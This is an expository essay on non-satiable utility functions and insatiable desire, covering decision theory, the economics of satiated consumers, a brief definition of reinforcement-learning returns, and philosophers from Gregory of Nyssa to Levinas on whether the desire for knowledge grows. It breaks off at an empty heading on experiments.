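# Non-satiable utility functions and insatiable desire in rational and learning agents

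## What does it mean for a desire or a utility function to be non-satiable?

A desire is non-satiable, or insatiable, if no amount of its object would end it. Philosophers have long made this claim about the desire for knowledge. Economists assume a mild form of it in their standard account of the consumer, who always prefers some other basket of goods to the one she has. Decision theorists ask whether the value a rational agent places on outcomes can rise without limit. The question also arises in artificial intelligence, because engineers train many systems to accumulate a numerical score, often with no level that counts as enough.

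"Non-satiable" can refer to three different properties. An agent may always prefer more of a thing to less, the value it places on the thing may have no upper limit, or its desire may grow stronger the more it has had. An agent can always prefer more even if it values each addition less than the last and values no amount above some fixed limit.

### Getting what one wants and ceasing to want it

Many philosophers treat a desire as a relation between a person and a proposition. On this view, Jamie's desire for a Persian rug is a desire that he have one, and it is satisfied exactly when he has one, regardless of how he feels. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) uses two cases to distinguish satisfying a desire from feeling satisfied. If someone wants a certain football team to win the World Cup and it does, their desire is satisfied even if they never hear the news.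 Someone who wants chocolate cake and eats a convincing imitation while blindfolded feels satisfied, but their desire is not satisfied.

Neither the truth of the desired proposition nor the feeling of satisfaction settles whether the desire has ended. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, therefore adds another sense of "satisfaction", which concerns how a desire ends. An appetite for food begins when eating becomes a goal that influences what a person does, and ends when eating stops being such a goal. It ends normally if the person eats and the body's satiation mechanisms then end the appetite. A pill that erases appetite also ends the desire, but without satisfying it. Wittgenstein made a similar point against Bertrand Russell. If people desired whatever removed their desire, then a man who lost his appetite for an apple because he was punched in the stomach would have wanted the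 punch.

Shaw's clearest example of a desire that is satisfied in one sense but not the other is an insatiable desire to eat. The person is eating, so she has what she wants, but her appetite does not subside. This suggests a good working definition of an insatiable desire as one that persists even when the agent obtains its object. The definition excludes ordinary hunger, which goes away after a meal even though it later returns. It is harder to apply outside the appetites, to which Shaw confines the argument. Biology gives some idea of how hunger is supposed to end, but it is much less clear what would count as the normal end of curiosity or the love of money.

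### Preferences, utilities and gambles

Economics and decision theory set the state of mind aside and start from a preference ranking, in which the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. Some philosophers would object that this changes the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), there is controversy over whether wanting water and desiring knowledge are fundamentally the same state of mind as preferring mangoes to peaches or craving gin. A ranking does leave out the way a desire starts and stops, so "the wanting never ends" has to be restated as "there is always something the agent would rather have".

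A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an option's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, an option with a one-in-four chance of utility 8 and otherwise utility 0 has an expected utility of 2.

Why should anyone choose by such averages? In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent will choose as if it did, provided that its preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

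- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then putting B in the place of A inside a larger gamble makes that gamble worse.

The continuity condition lets us assign utilities to outcomes. Suppose C has utility 0 and A has utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then B has utility 0.7. Utility in this sense measures the risks an agent would take to get an outcome, not pleasure. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, doesn't change the agent's choices among gambles, but other transformations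 generally do.

A satiation point, which economists also call a bliss point, is an outcome to which the agent prefers no other. Non-satiation means that there is no satiation point, so the agent always prefers some other outcome to the one it has. Utility is bounded if it always stays between a finite floor and a finite ceiling, whether or not it reaches them. It is unbounded if it lacks a finite floor, a finite ceiling or both. Marginal utility is the utility that one more unit adds, and it is diminishing if each unit adds less than the one before.

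### Four agents and a coin flip

Suppose four agents care only about the amount x of a single good, where x can be any number from zero upwards. Each holds 10 units, and a stranger offers to swap them for a coin flip between nothing and y units.

| Agent | Utility of x | Satiation point | Ceiling on utility | Wants an eleventh unit? | Accepts the coin flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | min(x, 10) | any amount from 10 up | 10, reached | no | never |
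| Exponential | 1 − e^(−x/10) | none | 1, never reached | yes | never |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + x) | none | none | yes | if y exceeds 120 |
| Linear | x | none | none | yes | if y exceeds 20 |

Suppose the prize is 30 units. The linear agent accepts, because the flip has an expected utility of 15, against 10 for keeping what it has. The logarithmic agent refuses, because the flip has an expected utility of ½ ln 31, about 1.72, against ln 11, about 2.40. It would accept if ½ ln(1 + y) were greater than ln 11, which requires a prize y of more than 120 units. The exponential agent's 10 units have a utility of 0.63. No prize has a utility above 1, so the flip's expected utility can't exceed 0.5, and the agent refuses any offer. The capped agent also refuses any offer, because the flip's expected utility is at most 5.

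The exponential agent always prefers more, as the logarithmic and linear agents do, yet like the capped agent it will not stake 10 units at even odds, however large the prize. Non-satiation and unboundedness are therefore different properties. A utility function with no upper bound cannot have a satiation point, because the utility at that point would be an upper bound. But a function with no satiation point can still have an upper bound.

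A utility function can have a satiation point and still be unbounded below. An agent with utility −(x − 10)² prefers exactly 10 units to any other amount, but its utility falls without limit as the amount grows past 10.

The logarithmic and exponential agents both have diminishing marginal utility, so that property does not decide the matter either. They differ in how fast the value of a further unit shrinks. Between the 11th unit and the 101st, it falls by a factor of about 9 for the logarithmic agent and about 8,000 for the exponential one. The shrinking additions still sum to infinity for the logarithmic agent, but they sum to 1 for the exponential agent.

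The logarithmic and exponential agents differ more when the chance of winning is small. If it is one in a hundred, the logarithmic agent still accepts the gamble, provided the prize exceeds 11^100 − 1 units, a number of 105 digits. The exponential agent refuses the gamble, whatever the prize, once the chance of winning drops below about 63 per cent. Accepting remote chances of large enough prizes is what causes problems for unbounded utility, most famously in the St Petersburg gamble, whose possible prizes are all finite but whose expected value is infinite. None of the four agents has a growing desire, meaning a desire whose strength increases with past fulfilment, because their utilities depend only on the amount they hold.

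### A ceiling means nothing without risk

If the agents never face a gamble, only the order of their utilities matters, so any transformation that preserves the order describes the same preferences equally well. For example, replacing u with 1 − e^(−u) turns the logarithmic function ln(1 + x), which has no upper bound, into x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1, and leaves the ranking of amounts unchanged. Similarly, applying 1 − e^(−u/10) to the linear agent's function gives the exponential agent's function. Any increasing function can be bounded this way, using the arctangent where utilities can also be negative. The process is also reversible, since −10·ln(1 − v) turns the exponential agent's bounded function v back into x.

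Without gambles, then, the exponential, logarithmic and linear agents are the same agent, and it makes no sense to ask whether its utility has a ceiling. The capped agent is still different because it ranks 10 and 11 units equally, and every order-preserving transformation keeps them equal. An agent's ranking therefore determines whether it is satiable, but boundedness describes its attitudes to risk and has meaning only when the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions restrict the permissible changes to a·u + b, which can move a ceiling but cannot remove or create one.

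Evidence from ordinary shopping therefore cannot show that human wants are unlimited in the stronger sense. People who always buy more when they can afford it show, at most, that they are not satiated. One would have to watch them gamble for very large stakes to learn whether their utility has an upper bound.

### The economists' axiom

Non-satiation entered economics as a technical assumption. Allouch and Le Van (2008), in *Walras and dividends equilibrium with possibly satiated consumers*, call it "seemingly innocuous" and say it has received much less attention than the other assumptions behind the theory of markets. The version economists rely on most is local non-satiation. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. Let X be the set of bundles a consumer could consume. Her preferences are locally non-satiated if, for every bundle x in X and every distance ε > 0, there is a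 bundle y in X with ‖y − x‖ < ε that she strictly prefers to x.

Such a consumer spends her whole budget. Let p be the list of prices, w her wealth and p·x the cost of a bundle x. Suppose her best affordable bundle x satisfies p·x < w. Cost changes only slightly when a bundle changes slightly, so every bundle within some distance ε of x also costs less than w. By local non-satiation, one of those bundles, y, is strictly better than x. She can afford y, so x is not her best affordable bundle, which contradicts the supposition. Hence p·x = w.

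The proof fails if the better bundle need not be nearby. Suppose a consumer cares only about the number of whole cakes she has, so that her utility is x rounded down. She has no satiation point, and her utility has no upper bound. But if cakes are 1 dollar each and she has 10.50 dollars, she can buy ten cakes and keep 50 cents, because half a cake is no improvement. In many models, any bundle that can be improved on also has a better bundle nearby. If mixing any bundle with a better one improves on the original, as Allouch and Le Van assume, then a small step towards the better bundle is a nearby improvement.

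The result about budgets helps prove the first welfare theorem, a central result in economics. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and supply equals demand. The theorem states that every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other way of sharing out the goods would help one person without hurting another. Suppose, for contradiction, that another way of sharing them out made Carol better off and nobody worse off. Carol's new bundle must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income. This step needs local non-satiation. If a bundle as good as the one a consumer bought cost less than her income, some bundle close to it would be strictly better and still affordable, and she would have bought that instead. Added together, the new bundles cost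 more than everyone's combined income, and so more than all the goods in the economy are worth. This is impossible, because the new bundles consist of those same goods.

### Markets whose consumers have had enough

A small bread economy shows what can go wrong when someone can be satiated. Ann owns two loaves and Bob owns one. Ann is indifferent among all amounts from one loaf upwards, while Bob always wants more. At a price of 1 dollar a loaf, Ann can keep her two and Bob his one, and neither can afford anything they like better. This is an equilibrium, but it is wasteful because giving Bob one of Ann's loaves would help him without making her worse off.

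McLennan (2020), in *Efficient Disposal Equilibria of Pseudomarkets*, restores efficiency by requiring consumers to choose the cheapest of equally good bundles. Any bundle as good as the one a consumer bought then costs at least as much as she spent, so the welfare argument holds again. But the rule exposes a second problem. Ann now buys one loaf and leaves a dollar unspent, while Bob can still afford only one loaf. No one buys the third loaf at any positive price, and at a price of zero Bob wants unlimited bread, so no equilibrium exists.

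Even without the rule about cheap bundles, there may be no equilibrium, meaning no prices that balance the market. McLennan repeats an example from economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in which three people trade probabilities of getting one of two objects. There is one unit of the scarce object and two units of the common one, and each person starts with a one-third chance of the scarce object and a two-thirds chance of the common one. Two of them prefer the scarce object and the third prefers the common one. If the scarce object has the higher price, the third person buys the common one outright and has income left over with nothing to spend it on. The other two cannot afford more than the one-third chances they began with, so a third of the scarce object goes unsold. If the scarce object does not have the higher price, each of those two demands all of it.

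Dreze and Aumann (1986) point out in *Values of Markets with Satiation or Fixed Prices* that, whatever the prices, some traders' satiation points may lie well inside their budgets. These traders then spend less than they could, and the economy as a whole has money left over. Dreze and Aumann propose sharing out the excess as dividends, so that each trader's budget is the value of what she owns plus her dividend. In the bread economy, Ann's spare dollar goes to Bob, who buys the third loaf. In the three-person example, the leftover income is divided equally between the two people who want the scarce object. Each can then buy exactly an even chance of it, and the market clears.

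Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, names two settings in which the problem arises naturally: the trade in probabilities just described, and an economy where ordinary prices are fixed and the prices of ration coupons adjust instead, of the kind that Müller and Drèze studied in *Optimality properties of rationing schemes* (1980). In both, the consumer chooses from a closed and bounded set, and a continuous utility function on such a set always reaches a maximum. Won and Yannelis (2011), in *Equilibrium theory with satiable and non-ordered preferences*, therefore regard satiation as the rule wherever choice sets have this form. They point out that Mas-Colell settled for a weaker notion, "equilibrium with slack", and gave no conditions for an ordinary equilibrium to exist. In McLennan's account of the result, the unspent income of sated consumers goes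 to the unsated ones.

Dreze and Aumann concede that some system of prices and dividends will support every Pareto efficient allocation, so the concept alone excludes very little. They narrow it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each participant according to what he or she adds to the possible coalitions. In a market with many small traders, the resulting dividends are never negative, and they are higher for people with a wider range of trades open to them. Allouch and Le Van object that somebody has to collect and distribute the money, which is hard to reconcile with a decentralised market. They show that, under their assumptions, a weaker condition than insatiability is enough. Satiation does no harm if the consumer has an equally good bundle beyond anything she could obtain through trade.

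### Is insatiability a cultural assumption?

Economists have also doubted the axiom. Allouch and Le Van write that "any moderately greedy person will testify to their occasional satiation". They add that people consume over a limited span of time, so it should not be surprising that their set of choices is bounded and that they therefore have a satiation point.

Pettini and Musikanski's *Doomed to Consume?* (2022) goes much further, calling non-satiation a myth, "a theoretical and cultural construction" that economists have mistaken for human nature. They trace it to nineteenth-century theorists such as William Stanley Jevons, who held that a new need arises whenever an old one is met. They contrast this with the views of John Maynard Keynes, who thought needs were limited, and of psychologists from Abraham Maslow onwards, who held that people can satisfy one need and move on to the next.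 They argue that the axiom supports the pursuit of ever higher national output, which harms the environment and well-being. They also cite the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that beyond a certain point further income adds less and less to well-being.

The usual reply is that the axiom is weak. It requires only that, for any bundle, some nearby bundle is better, and the better bundle need not contain more of anything. A consumer satisfies it if she would like slightly less noise, or if she has all the bread she wants but would enjoy a little more music. Maslow's picture of needs met one after another is therefore compatible with the axiom, as long as some want remains at every stage. Economists also have a methodological reason to keep it. Without some such assumption, a consumer could be indifferent among all bundles, so any purchase would maximise her utility and consumer theory would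 rule out nothing.

Pettini and Musikanski describe local non-satiation as the claim that for every bundle there exists a better one. This is plain non-satiation, because it omits the requirement that a better bundle exist arbitrarily close to the original. The cake buyer with 50 cents to spare shows that plain non-satiation does not guarantee that consumers spend their whole budget. Neither version implies that national output is maximised, since the better bundle might contain more leisure and less of everything else.

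The reply answers only part of the criticism. Allouch and Le Van note that textbooks normally express non-satiation as monotonicity, the assumption that more goods are better, which is much closer to the greed the critics have in mind. Preference also differs from welfare. Pettini and Musikanski observe that people go on earning and consuming after it has stopped doing them much good, which they consider irrational. But a consumer with non-satiated preferences would behave in just this way. Their evidence counts instead against treating a consumer's utility function as a measure of how well her life is going.

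### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that its designers have trained or built it to accumulate. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. The agent picks its actions from what it has observed using a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to raise the expected return. The return assigns a number to a whole history of steps, just as a utility function assigns a number to an outcome.

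## Why have philosophers said that the desire for knowledge grows as it is fulfilled?

None of the four agents in the coin-flip example becomes keener on a good by having had more of it. Many philosophers and theologians have thought that knowledge is different, and that people who learn things want to learn more. They have meant at least three things by this:

- The object is endless: there is always more to know, so the desire never arrives at its end.
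- The appetite grows: learning makes a person want to learn more strongly than before.
- Answers raise questions: whatever a person finds out gives them something new to ask.

Any of these can hold without the others. Someone who reads an endless encyclopedia with the same mild interest throughout has an endless object but no growing appetite. A child who gets more excited with each planet she learns about has a growing appetite, although there are only eight planets. A tax inspector may want to stop even though every answer raises two more questions. Only a growing appetite is a growing desire in the sense defined earlier, but philosophers' most fully developed arguments are for the others.

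### An object without end

Gregory of Nyssa (c. 335–c. 395) was a bishop in Cappadocia, in present-day Turkey. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gregory of Nyssa* credits him with a theory of unending intellectual and moral improvement, based on the idea that human beings exist to become like God, whose nature is infinite. Scholars call the doctrine epektasis, from a Greek word for stretching forward. Gregory set it out in the *Life of Moses*, his reply to a young monk who had asked how to become perfect.

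He had inherited a problem from Origen, a third-century Christian thinker. Origen suggested in *On First Principles* that created minds had once contemplated God and had fallen away because they became sated. If that happened once, it could presumably happen again, even to the blessed in heaven.

Gregory's answer is that nobody can have had enough of God. *Imagine That* (2016), an article on the doctrine, reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

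1. Only its opposite can limit a thing, as death limits life and darkness limits light.
2. Nothing outside God limits God, so anything that limited divine goodness would have to be an opposite within God's own nature.
3. The divine nature has no opposite, so divine goodness has no limit.
4. A finite creature cannot possess the whole of something unlimited, because it would have to be unlimited itself.
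5. The creature can always possess more than it does, so its desire has no stopping place.

In *Moses and the Vision of God*, a translated extract from his *Life of Moses*, Gregory of Nyssa reads Exodus as showing that desire grows as it is fulfilled. Moses has already seen God many times, yet he asks to see him as if he never had. God grants the request but also tells him that no one can see his face and live. Gregory thinks this refusal fulfils the request, because truly seeing God means never ceasing to desire him. He compares Moses's life to a ladder on which each rung leads to another.

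This changes what Moses wants from seeing the whole of God to seeing more than before. The first desire would always be frustrated, but the second can be satisfied at every stage and still continue. Like Shaw's insatiable eater, Moses keeps wanting more, but he also makes progress. *Imagine That* compares an insatiable bodily desire to drinking in a dream, where the dreamer stays just as thirsty no matter how many glasses he drinks.

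Step 4 is the weak point. As *Imagine That* observes, a finite glass lowered into a limitless ocean can still be full. A finite soul might likewise take in as much of God as it can hold and want nothing more. Gregory replies that exertion in pursuit of virtue enlarges the soul's capacity, so the glass expands as the water fills it. He also compares the soul to a round object gathering speed as it rolls down a mountain, except that the soul moves upwards, and what it has already seen makes it want to see more.

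Gregory believes both that God is endless and that the desire for God grows, but his argument from God's infinity supports only the first claim. A desire that halved with each new sight of God would never reach zero, but it would never grow either. Infinity also doesn't rule out boredom, since souls could still lose interest while there was more of God to contemplate. Gregory relies on his psychology of effort to explain why his souls don't lose interest as Origen's did, but he supports it with images and the example of Moses rather than a comparable proof.

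*Imagine That* raises the further difficulty of saying what exactly increases. Gregory holds that no creature knows God's nature directly, so a contemplative can't want more of this knowledge the way a financier who has some money wants more. At best he learns more about how God's power operates, much as a colour-blind newcomer to a city could learn from the position of the lit lamp when a traffic light is red. The article also considers whether the soul might contain a rule for endless growth, like the rule that generates the even numbers. It rejects the idea because such a rule defines a series that is already infinite, so nothing in it progresses. This objection seems hasty, since a formula can give a tree's height at every age without the tree already having all those heights.

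The idea of an endless object of desire doesn't depend on Gregory's theology of goodness. Cottingham, in *From desire to encounter* (2019), quotes René Descartes telling an interviewer in 1648 that, if he had made himself, he would have given himself greater knowledge, then greater knowledge still. Descartes distinguished the infinite, which no one can grasp, from the indefinite, like a count that can always go one number higher. The wish he describes is indefinite and shows non-satiation, since at every level he would prefer a little more knowledge, but the desire itself doesn't grow.

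### An appetite that learning enlarges

The classic text for the idea that knowledge increases the desire for it is a line that Wisdom speaks in Ecclesiasticus, a Jewish book of the second century BC: "They that drink me shall yet thirst." Read literally, the verse means only that the thirst continues, but readers have often taken it to mean that drinking increases the thirst.

Baruch Spinoza does make the stronger claim in his *Ethics* (1677). He distinguished three kinds of knowledge: opinion drawn from hearsay and unordered experience, reasoning from general principles, and direct insight into how particular things depend on God, whom he identified with nature. Proposition 26 of the fifth part states that the more capable a mind is of this insight, the more it desires it. Spinoza had defined desire as a person's own nature in so far as something determines it to act. He argues that a mind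 capable of understanding things in this way is to that extent determined to do so, and therefore that a more capable mind desires such understanding more.

The argument depends mostly on the step from capacity to desire. Many people can do long division and feel no urge to. Spinoza can reply that long division is not direct insight, and that a mind's power to understand is already a striving to understand. But then the proposition follows from his account of what minds are, and a reader who doesn't accept that account has little reason to accept the proposition. It also ties desire to ability, not to past fulfilment, so it implies a growing desire only if exercising the ability increases that ability. This assumption is plausible, and close to what Gregory said about exertion. Spinoza's next proposition is that the mind's greatest contentment comes from this same kind of knowledge, so the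 wise person in the *Ethics* wants more without being at all unhappy.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined curiosity as the desire to know why and how, and thought that only human beings have it. He called it a lust of the mind, and held that its delight in continually producing new knowledge exceeds the brief intensity of any bodily pleasure. His argument depends on curiosity lasting, and does not require it to grow stronger. It fits his general view that happiness is a steady progress of desire from one object to the next, with no final good at which a person could stop.

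### Aquinas on whether pleasure causes thirst

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, discussed the verse from Ecclesiasticus with more care than anyone mentioned so far. In the part of his *Summa Theologiae* that appears in English as New Advent's *The effects of pleasure*, he asks whether pleasure causes thirst, or desire, for itself. He begins with three objections to his own view. The first is that pleasure is the rest in which desire ends, so it can't start desire again. The second is that people desire what they lack and take pleasure in what they have. The third is that pleasure often leads to distaste, which is incompatible with desire. He then cites, against these objections, Jesus's saying that whoever drinks the water of a certain well will thirst again. Augustine had taken the water to stand for bodily pleasures.

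Aquinas replies that "thirst" strictly means a craving for something one does not have, but can also refer more loosely to an intensity of feeling that excludes distaste.

According to Aquinas, a complete pleasure doesn't cause craving, because nothing is missing. But people often possess things incompletely, for two reasons. Some things come in parts, so a man who enjoys the first half of a verse wants to hear the second, and a diner enjoying his meal wants the rest of it. Other things are whole in themselves, but a person grasps them little by little. Aquinas's example is knowledge of God in this life, where a faint perception gives a person delight, and the delight makes him thirst for perfect knowledge.

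Aquinas thinks that intellectual and spiritual pleasures cause thirst, in the looser sense, more than any others. Bodily pleasures become unpleasant when they increase or go on too long, because they push the body beyond its natural condition. Someone who is full grows tired of food and may look for some other pleasure. Pleasures of the mind perfect a person's nature instead of overloading it, so they are most delightful when they are most complete. Aquinas allows one exception, which is that contemplation uses bodily powers that get tired. His purest case is the angels. He thinks they know God perfectly, lack nothing and never get bored, yet the Bible says that they desire to look at him.

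He adds that a remembered pleasure naturally arouses desire if the person is again in the condition in which they enjoyed it. A man remembers dinner with longing when he is hungry, but with disgust when he has just overeaten.

The economists' term "satiation" can mislead here, because the angels are at a satiation point without being fed up. Only those who possess something incompletely want more of it, and that desire has an end. A student's desire for knowledge might grow with every theorem he learned until he understood everything, and then stop. Aquinas's view therefore allows a desire to grow and still be satiable.

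Aquinas's claim that we never tire of the mind's pleasures is hard to test, because he can attribute any weariness with study to the body. But some weariness doesn't seem bodily. A chess player who is tired of studying one opening may still have the energy to study another. Aquinas might reply that she is tired of repetition, not of understanding, but then her continued interest depends on there being more that she doesn't yet understand.

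The neighbouring articles contain a better argument for a growing appetite, although Aquinas does not present it as one. He says that taking pleasure in reasoning helps us reason, because we attend more closely to what pleases us. A person who enjoys an activity also carries it out more eagerly and carefully. If closer attention leads to more understanding, and more understanding to more pleasure, then each success strengthens the motive for the next attempt. This explains how the desire could grow, which neither Ecclesiasticus nor the argument from infinity does, but it would also apply to activities other than seeking knowledge, such as playing the violin.

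### Does the desire to know come to rest?

Aquinas thought that the desire for knowledge can ultimately be satisfied. As *Aquinas and the Human Desire for Knowledge* (2005) explains, he combined Aristotle's idea that people desire knowledge by nature with the Neoplatonic idea that things return to their source, and concluded that the desire to know ends in knowledge of God. He argued that a man who sees an eclipse wonders what caused it and keeps inquiring until he knows what the cause is. Since God is the first cause of everything, people remain unsatisfied until they know what God is, and not merely that God exists. Imai (2011), in *Contemplation and the Human Animal in the Philosophy of St. Thomas Aquinas*, quotes his conclusion that final and perfect happiness can only be the vision of the divine essence. In this life, he thought, people can have only the imperfect happiness of contemplation.

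Imai also notes that, for Aquinas, creatures never know God fully. Aquinas still rejects Gregory's conclusion that the blessed go on wanting to know more for ever, because he thinks of them as full glasses in the ocean. They see God directly and as completely as they are able to, so their desire is at rest, although God exceeds what they can take in. Both men think God is infinite, but Gregory thinks that creatures never see God's nature directly and that their capacity keeps expanding.

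John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the next generation, severely criticised Aquinas's account. Aquinas held that the proper object of the human intellect is the nature of material things, and that the intellect comes to know higher things through them. One of Scotus's objections was that no power can reach beyond its own object, so such an intellect could never see God unless it became a different power. He took the intellect's object to be being in general, which includes God. Aquinas's defence is that seeing God is a supernatural end, which human beings reach through grace and not by their own powers. This answers the objection that seeing God would be impossible, but leaves unclear how a natural desire can aim at something beyond nature.

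Scotus also distrusted arguments that a desire must be capable of fulfilment because it exists. When discussing whether reason can prove the soul's immortality, he argued that to show a desire is natural, meaning built into a thing, one must first show that the thing is capable of what it desires. Using the desire to prove the capability is therefore circular. If he is right, people's restless curiosity is not evidence that anything would satisfy it.

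### Answers that raise questions

Kant, in section 57 of his *Prolegomena* (1783), attributed this restlessness to the way explanation works. When we explain an event from experience, we cite some earlier condition, and we can then ask why that condition held. Every such answer "gives rise to a fresh question", so experience never fully satisfies anyone who reasons about it. His examples are the questions of how large and how old the world is, and whether anything happens freely. He describes a hunger for completeness that leads people to the ideas of a soul, the world as a whole and God, though they can never confirm these by experience.

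Kant distinguished this from the endlessness of ordinary research. Mathematics and natural science have limits but no boundaries. They are never finished, since there is always another theorem or force to discover, but nothing that belongs to them is out of reach. Metaphysics has a boundary, where people can see that there is something further but cannot know what it is. A mathematician can therefore go on forever without the frustration that a metaphysician meets. In both cases the desire for knowledge moves on to the next question, but Kant does not claim that it grows.

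The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher turned Kant's remark into a general principle. A question rests on presuppositions, and people can ask it only once those presuppositions are available to them. Rescher (2009) points out in *The Reach of Ignorance* that Julius Caesar could not have wondered how much tungsten his sword contained, because nobody had the concept of tungsten. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* reports his similar example that the ancient Romans could not have predicted what computers would do to society. In *Question Dynamics*, Rescher adds that changes in knowledge make new presuppositions available, so one era may answer a question that another could not have posed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* gives his principle of "erotetic propagation" ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"), which holds that each newly answered question adds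 a presupposition for at least one more open question, and from which he infers that science will never end.

Suppose there are N open questions, and each answer closes one of them and opens at least one new question. After n answers, there are at least N − n + n = N open questions. The number stays at N if every answer opens exactly one new question, and rises to N + n if every answer opens two. So the principle as stated implies that open questions never run out, but their number grows only on the further assumption that some answers open more than one new question.

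The principle is easy to satisfy if any question counts, since one can follow every discovery by asking who else knows about it. It is much less certain that every answer opens another question worth asking. Kant's regress is easier to defend, because one can ask "and why is that?" about any explanation from experience, but repeating that question hardly produces a growing variety of questions.

Rescher sometimes goes further and writes that the more people learn, the vaster their ignorance becomes. This is hard to reconcile with his view, in the same chapter, that ignorance can't be measured. In the later *A paradox of cognition*, Rescher (2014) makes the more defensible claim that the more we know, the more fully we realise how ignorant we are. People can't identify something as a fact they don't know, because that would require knowing it, but they can identify questions they can't answer.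 As they gather such questions, they become more aware of their ignorance, whatever its total size.

Still, a question can be open without anyone caring about it, so Rescher's principle applies to desire only if an inquirer wants answers to whatever questions arise. William Stanley Jevons's view that each satisfied need gives rise to another, by contrast, was already about wanting.

### Wanting as a lack

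Plato's *Gorgias* gives a famous reason to think that an endless desire for knowledge would be a misfortune. Socrates compares a temperate man to someone who fills sound jars and then has no more trouble, and an intemperate man to someone whose jars leak, so that he must pour day and night or suffer. His opponent, Callicles, thinks the man with full jars lives like a stone, and that all the pleasure is in the pouring.

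Toiviainen (2017) notes in *'The Instigator of All Vicious Actions'* that Gregory used the image too, and that he reserved his praise of insatiable enjoyment for communion with God. Neither a leaking jar nor an expanding glass stays full, but the glass keeps what goes into it. Knowledge seems more like the glass, at least for people who remember what they learn, which is one reason to think insatiable curiosity is better than insatiable greed.

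Plato gave a different reason in the *Philebus*. He regarded many pleasures as mixed because they relieve a pain, as eating relieves hunger. He considered the pleasures of learning pure because no painful hunger for learning comes before them and forgetting does not in itself hurt. This protects learning from the complaint about leaking jars, but if no hunger comes before learning, it is unclear why learning should leave people hungrier.

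Arthur Schopenhauer, in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), thought that all willing comes from lack and is therefore suffering. When a wish is satisfied, a new one immediately replaces it, and if none comes, the person is bored. On this view, a desire for knowledge that kept growing would bring more and more suffering. Schopenhauer valued knowing chiefly as a kind of contemplation in which a person stops wanting anything. He thought such moments were peaceful because desire was absent, whereas Spinoza thought a person could be content while still desiring.

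*Insatiable Desire* (Ellis, 2013) argues that lack is only one way to understand insatiable desire. Fiona Ellis begins with desires that people plainly satisfy, such as her own for a glass of wine, and quotes the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who held that creatures are born only with desires that can be satisfied. Babies get hungry, for example, and there is food. Lewis concluded that a longing which nothing in this world satisfies probably has its object in another world. Scotus's circle is a problem for this argument, because one would need to know that the longing is like a baby's hunger before inferring that it has an object.

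*The Quest for God* (Ellis, 2019) compares two accounts of insatiable desire. Jean-Paul Sartre held that human beings fundamentally desire to be God, a conscious being that lacks nothing. He thought such a being impossible, so the desire can never be fulfilled. On this kind of model, a desire is insatiable because it never reaches its object, and reaching it would end the desire. Emmanuel Levinas, a theist, thought that hunger and thirst fit this model but that the desire for God does not, because its object "hollows out" more desire instead of satisfying it. Friedrich Nietzsche also described desire as an overflow, but not one caused by God. *Love and Desire in Nietzsche and Levinas* (Ellis, 2023) finds significant common ground between Nietzsche and Levinas.

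Levinas, in almost the same terms as Gregory, describes a desire that deepens through contact with its object. But he doesn't mean a desire for knowledge. He believed that no one can grasp the object of this desire in thought, and that people approach God only by being moved to act morally. Extending his account to curiosity is reasonable for someone who loves inquiry for its own sake, but it doesn't fit a person who just wants to know what time the train leaves.

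### Questions that close

A passenger who wants to know when her train leaves stops wanting to know once she learns that it leaves at 9.14. This is a problem for anyone who says that the desire for knowledge is never satisfied. Dennis Whitcomb, in *Curiosity Was Framed* (2010), argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge and that knowing the answer satisfies it. Jane Friedman, in *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), holds that people should not inquire into a question while they believe an answer to it. If the passenger kept wondering about the time while knowing it, we would suspect that something had gone wrong with her.

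She may soon want to know which platform the train leaves from, but that is another desire. Ellis makes the same point about wine. Wanting a glass today is a different desire from wanting one yesterday, and it doesn't mean that yesterday's desire went unsatisfied. So even an endless series of satiable desires is not an insatiable desire. Ellis also mentions distinctively human desires that seem satiable, such as wanting to do a crossword, though she leaves open whether Lewis or Levinas could explain them away.

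So if anything grows, it must be either the stock of questions a person wants answered or a general love of finding things out, and one can grow without the other. Suppose a botanist wants to answer ten questions about mosses at the start of her career and two hundred at the end, but has always been willing to spend two evenings a week on them. Her stock of questions has grown, but her love of botany, measured by what she gives up for it, has not changed. Her colleague has only ever worked on one question, the ancestry of a single fern. Each partial result has made him more determined, and he now works every night of the week. His desire to know has grown, but it will end if he finds the answer.

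Kant's regress and Rescher's principle could at most explain the botanist's longer list. Gregory, Spinoza and Aquinas, in his remarks on attention, try to explain the kind of increasing devotion her colleague has. Their explanations rely on claims about how minds work, which experiments can partly check. Neither botanist's case shows that a desire for knowledge must grow, and someone who learned a great deal about ferns and then lost interest in them would not be irrational.

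## Does curiosity grow with knowledge in experiments?

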